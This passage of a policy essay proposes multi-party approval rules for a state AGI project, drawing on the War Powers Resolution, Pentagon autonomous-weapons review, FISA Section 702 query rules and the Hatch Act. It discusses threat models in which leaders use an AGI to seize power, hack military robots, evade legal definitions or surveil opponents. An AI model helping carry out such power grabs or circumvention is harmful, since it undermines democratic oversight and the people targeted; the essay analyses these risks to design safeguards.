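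The table below applies these designs to three requests. In this example, the list includes profiling but not tax audits, the threshold and the catch-all both start at one million people, counted broadly, and the exemption covers anything affecting fewer than 100 people.

| Request | List only | Threshold only | List plus catch-all | List with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder all tax audits | No approval | Approval | Approval | No approval |
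| Build a profile of one judge | Approval | No approval | Approval | No approval |
| Translate a health leaflet for every household | No approval | Approval | Approval | No approval |

The list with an exemption does worst because it misses both of the dangerous requests. Profiling a judge directly affects one person, but it could help a government put pressure on a court whose decisions affect everyone. The number of people directly affected is therefore a poor basis for exempting surveillance or force. The EU avoids this mistake by denying the exemption to any listed system that profiles people, even if the system's task is narrow.

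The list plus a catch-all is safer, and it sends only the leaflet to a panel unnecessarily. Limiting the catch-all to outputs that could change how the state treats people would avoid that unnecessary review. Exemptions could still help if they named harmless types of task, such as sorting files without ranking them. This combination seems better than any of the four designs in the table, but it depends on someone noticing that an unlisted request might have a large effect.

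The catch-all could also improve the list. Kaplow observed that judges gradually turn a standard into something like a rule as they decide one case after another. Similarly, if the catch-all keeps covering requests to choose whom the state inspects, the approvers could add a category for them to the list and stop estimating the effects of each one.

Adding a category should be easier than removing one. A project might let any single approver add a category immediately, but require all of them to agree before anyone removes it. Otherwise a leader could remove a category shortly before requesting a use it covers.

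## When should the use of force need several approvals?

American law already limits how long a president can use force without Congress's approval, but presidents of both parties have found ways around the limit. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends troops into "hostilities" to stop within about two months unless Congress consents. Congress never defined the word, and presidents have read it so narrowly that an attack may not count if it puts no Americans in danger. Under that reading, a president could use an AGI that commands drones to fight a whole war without asking Congress.

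### How the 60-day limit works

Congress passed the resolution over President Nixon's veto, after years of escalation in Vietnam that it had not authorized. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. The president must then end the operation within 60 days of the report, or of the date it was due, unless Congress authorizes the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days to withdraw forces safely.

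Under the War Powers Resolution, the president must stop fighting after 60 days unless Congress has authorized it, so Congress doesn't have to vote to end a war. This is a good feature for any approval rule, because a leader gains nothing by preventing a vote. But 60 days of fighting may settle a war before anyone votes, and an AGI directing a cyberattack might settle one in an afternoon.

The resolution also let Congress order forces home early, by a majority vote in both chambers that the president could not veto. Most lawyers think this power is unconstitutional because the Supreme Court struck down similar powers in 1983. According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), Congress must now pass a measure that the president can veto, so it may need two-thirds of each chamber to end a war that no majority approved. The automatic deadline is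 therefore the most important part of the resolution, but it applies only to hostilities.

The House of Representatives committee that drafted the resolution chose the word "hostilities" because it was broader than "armed conflict". The committee wanted to include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. However, it explained this in a report and not in the law. In 1975 the State Department's legal adviser gave Congress a narrower definition, under which American units had to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. That definition may not cover an attack on someone who can't shoot back.

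### Strikes on people who can't shoot back

In 2011 American aircraft and drones took part in NATO's bombing of Libya. The Obama administration reported the operation to Congress, but when the 60 days ran out it argued that the operation did not amount to hostilities. Just Security lists four factors behind the argument:

- the mission was limited, and the United States was supporting NATO in carrying out a United Nations resolution;
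- American forces were in little danger, because there were no ground troops and Libya could not effectively threaten the aircraft;
- the fighting was unlikely to escalate, again because there were no ground troops;
- the military means were limited, mainly to strikes on air defences and occasional drone strikes.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, disagreed. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee also disagreed and approved legislation stating that the operation, including the drone strikes, amounted to hostilities, but the administration did not change its position.

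The Trump administration went further in 2025, when it began bombing boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it accused of carrying drugs. It reported a strike to Congress in September. By November the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit had passed, and an unnamed senior official told the Washington Post that the resolution covers only operations that put American service members in harm's way. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the ships that launched them were too far away for the boats' crews to hurt anyone on board. CNN reported that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel also told lawmakers the strikes were not hostilities.

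The office's classified opinion reportedly treats the fighting as more serious. It relies on the idea that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, according to a New York Times report summarized in Executive Functions' *Boat Strikes + Drug-related Military Ops*. A lawyer could defend both positions, since they concern different bodies of law. But together they treat the conflict as serious enough to justify killing people, yet not to require a vote. The American Civil Liberties Union has sued to see the opinion, as it explains in *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

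In 2011, danger to American troops was one of several considerations in deciding whether the 60-day limit applied, and by 2025 it was nearly the only one. This makes the limit weaker as weapons improve. A state whose AGI directs drones and robots could destroy a city without putting any of its soldiers within range, and under the 2025 reading the 60 days would never begin. There would also be no political pressure from soldiers' deaths.

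### The Iran war

The conflicts of 2026 show that the trigger can also fail when troops are in obvious danger. In January, the Justice Department published a legal opinion on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Its lawyers concluded that the operation was not war in the constitutional sense, according to *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026). Their argument concerned Congress's constitutional power to declare war, but it used the same method of defining the category to exclude the operation.

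On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. President Trump reported this to Congress on March 2, so the 60-day deadline was May 1. On that day he wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated", because American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since a ceasefire on April 7. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told senators a day earlier that the 60-day clock stops during a ceasefire.

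By then 13 American service members had died in the war, and the Navy was blockading Iran's ports. On April 19 a destroyer had fired on an Iranian ship, which Marines then seized. The president's argument would be weak even without those shots, because the law also covers imminent hostilities. Anderson points out that Trump was repeatedly threatening to resume the attack at a moment's notice. Fortune's *Trump White House argues Iran war is over because of cease fire* (2026) reported that Katherine Yon Ebright, a war powers specialist at the Brennan Center, said nothing in the resolution suggests the clock can pause.

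Earlier presidents had set a precedent. In 1987 and 1988 the Reagan administration treated months of clashes with Iran in the Persian Gulf as separate incidents, each with its own report and its own 60-day period. The Biden administration did the same with strikes on Iran-backed militias. Brian Finucane, who co-wrote the Just Security article, calls this "salami slicing". Those presidents could at least describe each clash as a distinct event, but in 2026 the blockade continued throughout the supposed gap between hostilities.

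Trump notified Congress in July that hostilities with Iran had resumed on July 7, and his administration considered this the start of a new 60-day period (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*). That period would have ended in early September. The administration was still pursuing the war in late November (Anderson, 2026, *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*).

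In June, both chambers of Congress voted to direct the president to remove American forces from the Iran war, the first time they had agreed on such a measure since 1973, according to *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* (Zengerle, 2026). The strikes resumed two weeks later. A new attempt failed in the Senate in September by 49 votes to 50, according to *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* (CBS News, 2026). Democrats have since won control of both chambers, but they will not have enough votes to override a veto.

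Anderson thinks the resolution still constrains presidents a little, because they adjust the pace and scope of their operations so that they can claim to comply. In May, for instance, the administration described a new naval mission in the Strait of Hormuz as temporary, defensive and separate from the war. An approval rule for an AGI might provide as much restraint, even with a poor definition. But a government could also ask its AGI to design operations that fall just outside every definition in the rule, which would take human planners and lawyers a long time.

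### The case for flexibility

Presidents reply that they need room to act. Trump's July letter said he had ordered the strikes under his responsibility to protect Americans, and presidents have long claimed a right to order short military actions without a vote. *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* (Ruhl, 2026) traces the rise of this broad view of presidential power since the Korean War.

There are practical reasons for it too. Nobody knows at the start how long a conflict will last, and an enemy who knows the deadline can wait for it. A broad definition might also start the clock whenever a ship on a routine patrol returns fire. Several administrations have therefore argued that troops who defend themselves during an otherwise lawful mission have not been "introduced" into hostilities.

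This is a good argument for letting forces defend themselves immediately. It is a much weaker argument for bombing boats for months without a vote, since the government chose when to strike and had plenty of time to ask for one. A rule can exempt urgent defence without defining "force" narrowly in all other cases.

Trump has also suggested that the 60-day limit is unconstitutional, as Nixon argued in 1973. But the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress can generally impose it, and most later disputes have been about whether the limit applied to a particular operation.

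Just Security recommends that Congress define "hostilities", shorten the deadline considerably and cut off funding automatically when the deadline passes. Members of both parties have proposed such changes. The National Security Powers Act, which Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021, would have covered lethal force by or against American forces even if it was remote, which would have dealt with the argument about the boats. It would also have covered intermittent force, so dividing a campaign into short operations would not have avoided the law. But Congress would probably have to override a veto to enact any such changes, so they are unlikely to become law soon.

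### Approving a weapon and approving an order

The Pentagon also requires several officials to approve most autonomous weapons, separately from any decision to go to war. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. Before the military formally develops most such weapons, three senior officials must approve: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group must approve the weapon again before troops receive it. This is multi-party approval, although all the approvers ultimately answer to the president.

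The directive exempts several types, mainly weapons that attack only targets a human operator has selected, human-supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when the military need is urgent. Some of this may change, because the president ordered an update of the directive in a June 2026 memorandum.

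An AGI could make the first exemption very large. If it draws up a list of targets and an officer confirms each one after only a glance at the screen, the officer has arguably still selected them. Critics told a Washington hearing in September that AI may produce targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition, a weakness it shares with "hostilities".

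The larger gap is that the officials approve a type of weapon, not the orders a leader later gives it. A drone that passed every review for use abroad might work equally well against the country's own parliament. Forethought imagines robots that replace soldiers during a crisis and are told to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. In some circumstances, they would carry out an illegal order.

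Forethought's answer is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, but applying that rule requires a numerical threshold. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a threshold of 10,000 armed drones would be far too high. The count has to include everything under one person's command, because otherwise a leader could avoid the approval requirement by giving the same order to twenty small groups.

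The more an order changes the machines' objective, the more approvers it could require. One commander might move a group of drones to another stretch of border. Changing the drones' task from patrol to attack could require several officials, and sending them towards the capital could also require someone outside the military, such as a judge. This would keep routine movements fast and focus scrutiny on changes of purpose, which are easier to identify than the start of a war.

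Banning the use of autonomous weapons against a country's own people may be better than requiring any number of approvals. The ban could forbid them from firing at people anywhere inside the country, because a drone can check location. A ban on firing at citizens would be harder to apply, since a machine can't reliably tell who is a citizen and a leader could call protesters foreign agents. The drawback of a location-based ban is that human soldiers would have to do all the shooting at enemy troops inside the country during an invasion, though machines could still be allowed to shoot down missiles.

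### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon turn parts of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence bill on June 10, and the Arms Control Association reports that the bill would write the existing review of autonomous weapons into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and the military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would help anyone later checking whether an order should have gone to several approvers.

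The committee would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. This omission is significant because a president who picks from a list of strikes relies on whoever wrote the list.

Much of the text comes from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and large parts come from another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted it, so some limits on military AI have support in both parties. Kelly's provision is meant to keep lethal force under human authority, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust limits in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense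 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026).

None of the provisions the Association describes would require several people to approve an order to use force. The committee also wants a new command for robotic warfare, led by a single four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Generals of that rank already lead the military's other major commands, but those commands depend on thousands of people who can refuse an illegal order, and a robotic one would depend on far fewer.

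### Force as an effect on the target

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, drafted by a Google DeepMind researcher, gives the most careful definition of force in the recent proposals. Under this definition, an action is force if it is meant or likely to kill, hurt or incapacitate people or to destroy property. The definition depends on what happens to the target, so a drone strike counts even if the operator is in no danger. It also includes force by police, which the War Powers Resolution was never meant to cover.

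The framework's exception for cyber operations that could not physically hurt anyone is harder to defend. It would exclude an attack that erased an election office's records, though cyberattacks on power stations or hospitals would still count as force. Under this definition, bombing an unoccupied data center is force but wiping its servers remotely is not, even though the owner loses the data either way.

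The exception makes sense for a company that wants to approve cyber contracts quickly. A state AGI project needs a wider rule, because cyber operations could be one of the easiest ways for a small group to take power. Forethought describes a group that uses AI to seize control of the military's robots by hacking them. The hacking itself hurts nobody, and the attackers could say they were only testing the robots' security.

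One solution is to expand the definition of force to include cutting people off from money, communications or other essential services. It might be clearer to make disruptive cyber operations a separate category of use, since calling a frozen bank account "force" would invite the kind of dispute over meaning that made the term "hostilities" ineffective. In either case, threats should count, because a blockade can work without a shot being fired. The House committee had that sort of confrontation in mind in 1973.

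The table compares four tests. The last covers physical harm, the threat of it and the loss of essential services.

| Operation | Exchange of fire (1975) | Danger to own troops (2025) | Physical harm (contract framework) | Harm, threats and lost services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two warships fire at each other | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drones sink a boat whose crew can't shoot back | No | No | Yes | Yes |
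| Warships blockade a port before anyone has fired | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Hackers freeze an opposition party's bank accounts | No | No | No | Yes |

### Planning, target selection and doubtful cases

A definition of force also has to specify how early in the process approval is required. If only the final order to fire needs approval, an AGI may have chosen the target hours earlier, for reasons the approvers have no time to examine. The contract framework covers any AI that materially contributes to selecting targets, even if another company's system directs the weapon.

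The framework then exempts planning, logistics and intelligence analysis that supports human targeting decisions without replacing them. This boundary could easily fail, because a ranked list of suspicious buildings is intelligence analysis but can also be used to choose bombing targets. To address this, the framework includes a test, which a system fails if it works too fast, or produces too many recommendations, for the people checking them to evaluate each attack properly.

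Suppose an AGI recommends 600 targets a day to ten officers who each work eight hours. Each officer has eight minutes per target, which may be enough for a simple case. If the AGI recommends 6,000, each officer has 48 seconds per target. The framework doesn't set a minimum time, since cases differ, but its reviewers would consider the time per decision and the number of recommendations per person. A state project could require several approvals when the time per decision falls sharply, because it can measure the fall without knowing anything about the targets.

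Several independent people can't approve thousands of separate shots, but they could approve the plan, including who or what the AGI may attack, where, and for how long, and leave each strike to an accountable officer. Military staffs write many plans they never expect to use, so approval should probably come when a commander asks to load a plan into a system that controls real weapons. Any later change to the list of permitted targets would need new approval.

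Some operations will still be hard to classify. Under the contract framework, reviewers must resolve ambiguous cases "in favor of coverage", whereas presidents have resolved almost every doubt about "hostilities" in their own favour. The framework's approach will make some harmless operations wait, which is tolerable if urgent defence is exempt. In 2011, the government's own lawyers disagreed about whether the bombing of Libya counted as hostilities. Under such a rule, their disagreement would have been enough to require a vote.

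## When should domestic surveillance need several approvals?

The FBI already has an approval rule that a state AGI project could partly copy. Before an agent searches a certain intelligence database for an American, a colleague has to approve the search, and a search for a politician needs the deputy director's approval. Unlike the War Powers Resolution, this rule defines its central term. But FBI staff still broke the rules on a large scale for years, and an AGI could carry out the same surveillance without doing anything that meets the definition.

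### Collecting first and searching later

The messages in the database come from surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. For most other surveillance under the Act, the government must show a special court that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removed this step for foreigners abroad. Instead, the court approves a certification of the government's procedures, and that one decision covers a year of surveillance (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026).

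Intelligence agencies then choose the targets themselves and compel American phone and internet companies to hand over the messages. There were about 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect the messages that Americans exchange with targets. A later search of this material is a "query", which the Act defines as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" communications. A term might be a name, a phone number or an email address.

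### The FBI's tiers of approval

Every query must aim to find foreign intelligence, rest on specific facts suggesting that it will, and avoid retrieving much else. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) describes further requirements for queries about Americans, which depend on who the person is and how many searches the agent wants to run:

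- For any American, the agent must write down the facts that justify the query, and a supervisor or an FBI attorney must approve it.
- For a batch of queries run together, an attorney must approve. When the FBI introduced this rule in 2021, it applied to batches of 100 or more.
- For a religious organization or a prominent member of one, an attorney must approve.
- For a public official, political candidate, political organization or journalist, the deputy director must approve.

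The rule therefore depends on both the category of person queried and whether the number of queries passes a threshold. Several of its tiers were FBI policy before Congress made them law in April 2024, in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. That Act introduced prior approval for every query about an American and barred political appointees from approving batch queries and certain sensitive queries. It also required the Justice Department to audit each query about an American within 180 days. It banned queries meant only to find evidence of a crime, except to prevent death or serious injury or to meet a duty to disclose evidence in court.

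The 2024 Act also loosened the rules by adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence, so a query about drugs can now meet a standard that it might have failed before.

Most queries need only one approver, and all the approvers work for the FBI, so this is not quite multi-party approval. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, declined the inspector general's request for an interview about his approvals of sensitive queries.

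### How the rules failed

Justice Department lawyers who audit the queries saw a growing number of improper ones from about 2016. Some FBI staff misunderstood the standard, and the software let them search for many people at once with a single justification, so one mistake could cause many violations. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's procedures, as staff applied them, were inconsistent with the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches.

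The FBI then required a written justification but let staff pick one from a drop-down menu, and the violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the auditors found improper queries about people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, suspects in the attack on the Capitol, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In each case staff had no specific reason to expect the search to find what the rules allowed them to look for. Whatever the staff's motives were, a leader who wanted to spy on opponents would ask for much the same searches.

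The extra protections also depended on staff labelling queries correctly. In 2021 the auditors found more than 60,000 mislabelled queries, and over 90% of these were searches for Americans that staff had not marked as such.

One tier did have an approver outside the executive branch. From 2018, the FBI needed a court order before reading the results of certain searches for evidence of crime. By September 2021 it had never applied for one, although the Justice Department had reported several violations of the requirement. The department also told the court that the FBI had run no such searches about Americans in three months, a claim that the court said "strains credulity". An independent approver is little help if the people making requests can decide that none of their requests needs approval.

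Software changes seem to have helped. In 2021 the FBI stopped including Section 702 data in every search by default. It also replaced the menu of reasons with a blank text box, so staff had to explain each query in their own words.

The FBI ran 119,383 queries about Americans in 2022, 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the intelligence agencies' *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. More than half of the fall from 2022 to 2024 came before the 2024 Act, so the Act can't account for all of it. Queries rose 34% in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase. The FBI gave no reason for the rise in its letter to Congress, The Record reported.

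The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded that widespread improper searching appears to have stopped and most of the remaining violations were administrative mistakes, such as typing errors. But it examined only one year of queries after the Act and would not say the problem was over.

### The filtering tool

The yearly counts may also be too low. The inspector general found that an advanced filtering tool in the FBI's main database for this material generated queries that the FBI did not track.

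Filtering records that someone has already opened can have the same result as searching them. If an agent opens a foreign target's messages and filters them by an American's name, the agent sees the same messages that a search of that file for the name would have found.

The legal definition seems broad enough to cover this, since the agent has used a term to retrieve messages. The software was at fault, because it recorded only some ways of retrieving messages. An untracked query can't appear in the yearly count, and auditors who check every query the FBI has labelled as being about an American won't see it either. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony published by the Brennan Center that, because the FBI failed to track all its searches, the true number "may be much higher".

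A state AGI project would face this problem more often, because its software would change constantly and the AGI could write new tools itself. A safer approach would be to record every retrieval of data about a person at the database, whichever tool made the request, so that new tools are covered from their first day.

### The renewal fight of 2026

The 2024 Act extended Section 702 for two years, to April 20, 2026. House Republican leaders could not pass a five-year renewal or the 18-month one President Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law to April 30, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026). The House then passed a three-year renewal, but the Senate declined to take it up. Both chambers agreed on a second extension of about six weeks, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

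Democratic support for Section 702 collapsed that spring after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). Another short extension failed on June 11 (*House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, Roll Call, 2026), and the law expired the next day.

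The surveillance continued anyway because the court had reportedly approved a new certification in March, and a transitional rule keeps that certification in force until March 17, 2027. Congress set an expiry date so that it would have to reconsider the law periodically, but the surveillance could continue for nine months after Congress missed the deadline. If a state AGI project's approval rules include an expiry date, permissions already granted under them should end on the same day.

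The main dispute is whether the government should need a warrant to search Section 702 data for an American. In mid-November Congress had still not decided whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

### Surveillance without a query

Penn CERL, a centre for ethics and the rule of law at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that no one knows what a message in the database contains until a query retrieves it. When people do the reading, the query is therefore a sensible point at which to require approval, because an American's privacy is mostly intact until someone searches.

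An AGI could read every message as it arrives. An official might then ask it each morning whether anything needs attention, and learn that a journalist is about to publish a leaked document. The official never typed the journalist's name or any other search term, so the request would probably not count as a query about an American, and nobody would ask the deputy director to approve it.

Written justifications would also become less useful. The FBI's blank box works partly because an agent has to think of a reason and type it. An AGI could write a different, plausible reason for each of 19,000 campaign donors in a few seconds.

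### Collection, analysis or output

A project could instead require approval when data enters the system, when the system analyses a person, or when it produces information about someone identifiable.

Requiring several approvals to collect data is the easiest rule to apply, because connecting a new source of data is a distinct event that doesn't happen often. It also gives the strongest protection, since nobody can misuse data that the system doesn't have. But it doesn't limit what officials do with the data after it is collected.

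The approval requirement would also have to cover data that the government already holds for other reasons. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems for surveillance and policing in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found that using centralized administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment was one feature that enabled authoritarian practices, and that such features appear in democracies as well as autocracies. Connecting tax records to a police system should therefore need approval even though the state collects no new data.

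If the system reads everything, no panel could approve each analysis. If each of the 349,823 targets exchanged messages with three different Americans, the system would analyse about one million Americans. A rule could instead require approval only when the system starts a lasting file on someone or combines records about them from separate databases. This would fit the theory, which some judges accept, that many small observations can add up to a search.

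Requiring approval when the system reports on someone is more practical. If it reported on one in 100 of those Americans, it would produce about 10,000 reports a year, not many more than the FBI's 7,413 queries in 2025. If each review took ten minutes, one panel could review them all in under five hours a day.

The National Security Agency already does something similar. Its reports usually replace an American's name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. person", and a reader who wants the name must show a need to know it. In 2025 the agency revealed 24,487 identities in response to such requests, nearly twice as many as in 2024. ODNI attributes the increase to one report about foreign attempts to hack critical infrastructure. An output rule would need to allow the quick release of a long list of hacking victims without making it as easy to release a list of campaign donors.

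"Output" would also need a broad definition. It should include a report that identifies a woman without naming her, for example by calling her the only doctor in a certain village. It should also include cases where the system sends a risk score to another computer, or cancels someone's passport itself, without any official reading a report.

The best combination is probably approval for each new connection to a database and for each output about an identifiable person, with stricter requirements for politicians, journalists and judges. Keeping lasting files should also need approval, because a leader who later removed the output rule could read them all at once.

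### The contract framework's ban on profiling

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* counts data as acquired once it enters a system where the company's AI processes it, even if the agency's own policies don't call this "collection". An agency therefore can't avoid the standard by redefining "collection", as presidents did with "hostilities".

The framework also covers data the government buys, including location records, financial records and social media activity. Otherwise an agency could buy information it would need a court order to demand. Some senators want to restrict these purchases by law, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*.

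The standard bans only profiling, so acquiring data doesn't breach it. An agency could load every citizen's bank records into the system and still comply, as long as the system produced no profiles, risk scores or predictions about people who weren't already under investigation. A state project would need a separate rule for when loading data requires several approvals.

The framework is stricter about the system's output. A list of identified people counts as individual profiling even if the system produced it by applying the same statistics to everyone. A judge must approve the analysis of each individual who is an American citizen or permanent resident, or who is on American soil. Approval for a whole population or dataset is not enough, so a Section 702 certification wouldn't qualify. The requirement also covers Americans' messages that an agency collected while targeting foreigners.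 A company that adopted the framework would require by contract the kind of court approval that Congress can't agree on, at least for analysis by the company's AI.

Under another clause, if the AI's analysis of bulk data flags someone, a human must find facts about that person from an independent source before sustained analysis can begin. Otherwise, the AI's flag alone could justify the investigation.

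The weakest part is an exemption for "overt, publicly acknowledged government data analysis for non-intelligence purposes". In the earlier example, the finance minister's reordering of tax audits might qualify if the minister announced it. Publicity helps people notice an abuse, but they may not be able to see how the ranking works. A state project should drop this exemption for any analysis that helps decide whom the state investigates.

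### Speed and missed threats

The government argues that restricting this surveillance would lead to deaths. In November three senior officials, including the attorney general, warned Congress that delay in restoring Section 702 would endanger people at home and troops abroad. NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the programme. These are good reasons to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but the 60% figure doesn't show how often searches for Americans contributed to the briefing.

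Several FBI and Justice Department employees told the inspector general that agents may now avoid searches they should run and so miss critical threats. The inspector general didn't investigate why the number of searches had fallen, so the evidence is anecdotal. But at least some of the searches that agents stopped running were probably proper.

An AGI could reduce this risk, because agents would no longer have to guess whose name to search for. It could read the messages the government lawfully holds and send approvers an alert with the evidence but not the person's name. The approvers would then decide whether to reveal the name. However, a machine would read every message in the database, which many people would reasonably dislike, and a leader who got rid of the approvers would have a very powerful tool.

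Opponents of a warrant also make a legal argument. *Section 702*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully has. It notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that a query is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. It compares this to a tax fraud investigation, in which FBI agents can get the suspect's tax returns from the tax authority without a warrant.

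Federal tax law generally requires investigators to get a judge's order before they use someone's tax return to investigate a crime unrelated to tax. Congress can therefore limit how the government reuses data it already holds, whether or not the Constitution requires such limits. These limits would matter much more with an AGI, which could combine everything the state has lawfully obtained about a person.

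The framework's rule for Americans needs an exception for emergencies, which it currently lacks. If a life is in danger, one officer could reveal a name immediately while the system notifies the approvers. If they didn't agree within a day, the system would hide the file again. To discourage overuse, the project could borrow from the FBI's 2023 rules, which set escalating penalties for staff whose negligence repeatedly leads to improper queries.

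## Which electoral and partisan uses should be barred or need approval?

Almost everything a government does well helps the people in power win the next election. If an AGI pays flood victims within a day instead of a month, some of them will vote for the president as a result. A rule that required approval for any use that helps the incumbent would therefore cover most of the government's work. A rule against rigging elections would be too narrow, since a leader can use an AGI to win unfairly without tampering with ballots.

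It helps to separate four classes of use, because they need different rules.

| Use | Example | Rule that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Running elections | Finding duplicate names on the voter roll | Approval by rival parties and an independent official |
| Persuading voters | A chatbot that argues for a candidate | Ban for parties and candidates; approval for campaigns on disputed policies |
| Planning for a party or leader | Choosing where the president's party should campaign | Ban, with equal access to strategic advice as a backstop |
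| Ordinary public communication | Explaining how to claim a benefit | Disclosure; approval for mass messages just before an election |

For these uses, some of the approvers should come from rival political parties, because even ten approvers would all gain from the same abuse if they all belonged to the president's party.

### The Hatch Act

The US Hatch Act has limited partisan activity by federal employees since 1939. Its regulations, published in the eCFR, define political activity as activity "directed toward the success or failure" of a party, partisan candidate or partisan group. Employees can't do this at work, though most can campaign in their free time. They may never use their official authority to affect an election's result, according to Casemine's *5 CFR 734.302* (2016).

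This definition depends on an activity's aim, not its effect, so an agency can pay flood victims quickly even if that wins votes. The drawback is that someone has to determine what an official intended.

The Act also exempts the president and vice president, and it lets many senior appointees and White House staff do political work on duty as long as the Treasury doesn't pay the extra cost. These exemptions are reasonable for people, since a president also leads a party and is never really off duty, but extending them to the use of an AGI would be a mistake because they would exempt the person best placed to misuse it. A state project could leave the president free to campaign but forbid the AGI to help.

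Repaying the cost is also a poor safeguard when the work is cheap. In July 2026 the Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the Hatch Act, took one day to close a complaint about Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's appearance at a campaign rally. The complaint came from The Steady State, a group of former national security officials. *OSC Produced No Records Supporting Closure of Hegseth Hatch Act Complaint* (The Steady State, 2026) reports that the closing letter said the government had been repaid a share of his travel costs. An AGI might write an excellent campaign strategy for a few dollars of computing power, which any campaign could easily repay.

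### The ban on paying for propaganda

Congress separately forbids agencies to spend money on "publicity or propaganda" that it hasn't authorized. In a decision on the Department of Education, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, explained that it applies the ban to material that is covert, purely partisan or self-aggrandizing. Any amount counts, even one dollar or a retweet, according to Protect Democracy (2026), an advocacy group.

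In the best-known case, the Department of Education paid the commentator Armstrong Williams to speak regularly about President Bush's school reform law. GAO's *Department of Education--Contract to Obtain Services of Armstrong Williams* (2005) found that the comments were covert propaganda because the department had not made sure audiences knew it was paying for them. The department could have promoted the same law openly. GAO also found that the department had broken the Antideficiency Act, which bars agencies from spending money that Congress has not made available. The department disagreed, but GAO rejected its defence the following July, according to Davis (2006), in *GAO Restates Criticism of Agency's Publicity Efforts*.

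GAO found that television advertisements about changes to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, passed all three tests because they clearly identified their source, did not glorify the agency and were not purely partisan. A government may therefore use public money to promote a law that its opponents strongly dislike.

The test for covert material would work well for an AGI, because an auditor can check whether people knew who was behind a message. The partisan test is much weaker. According to Common Cause (2025), GAO counts a message as partisan only if it is "completely devoid of any connection with official functions", so a single sentence about those functions may be enough for an attack on the opposition to pass. An AGI could add such a sentence to every message it writes.

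### The shutdown banners

The weakness mattered in October 2025, when Congress failed to pass a budget and much of the federal government closed. The housing department announced on its website that "The Radical Left in Congress shut down the government" and that it would use its available resources to help Americans in need. The Justice Department also blamed Democrats on its websites, according to OPB's *Trump administration uses taxpayer dollars to blame Democrats for government shutdown* (2025). At the Department of Education, employees' automatic email replies blamed Democrats, and a lobbyist told Education Week (2025) that this violated the employees' rights.

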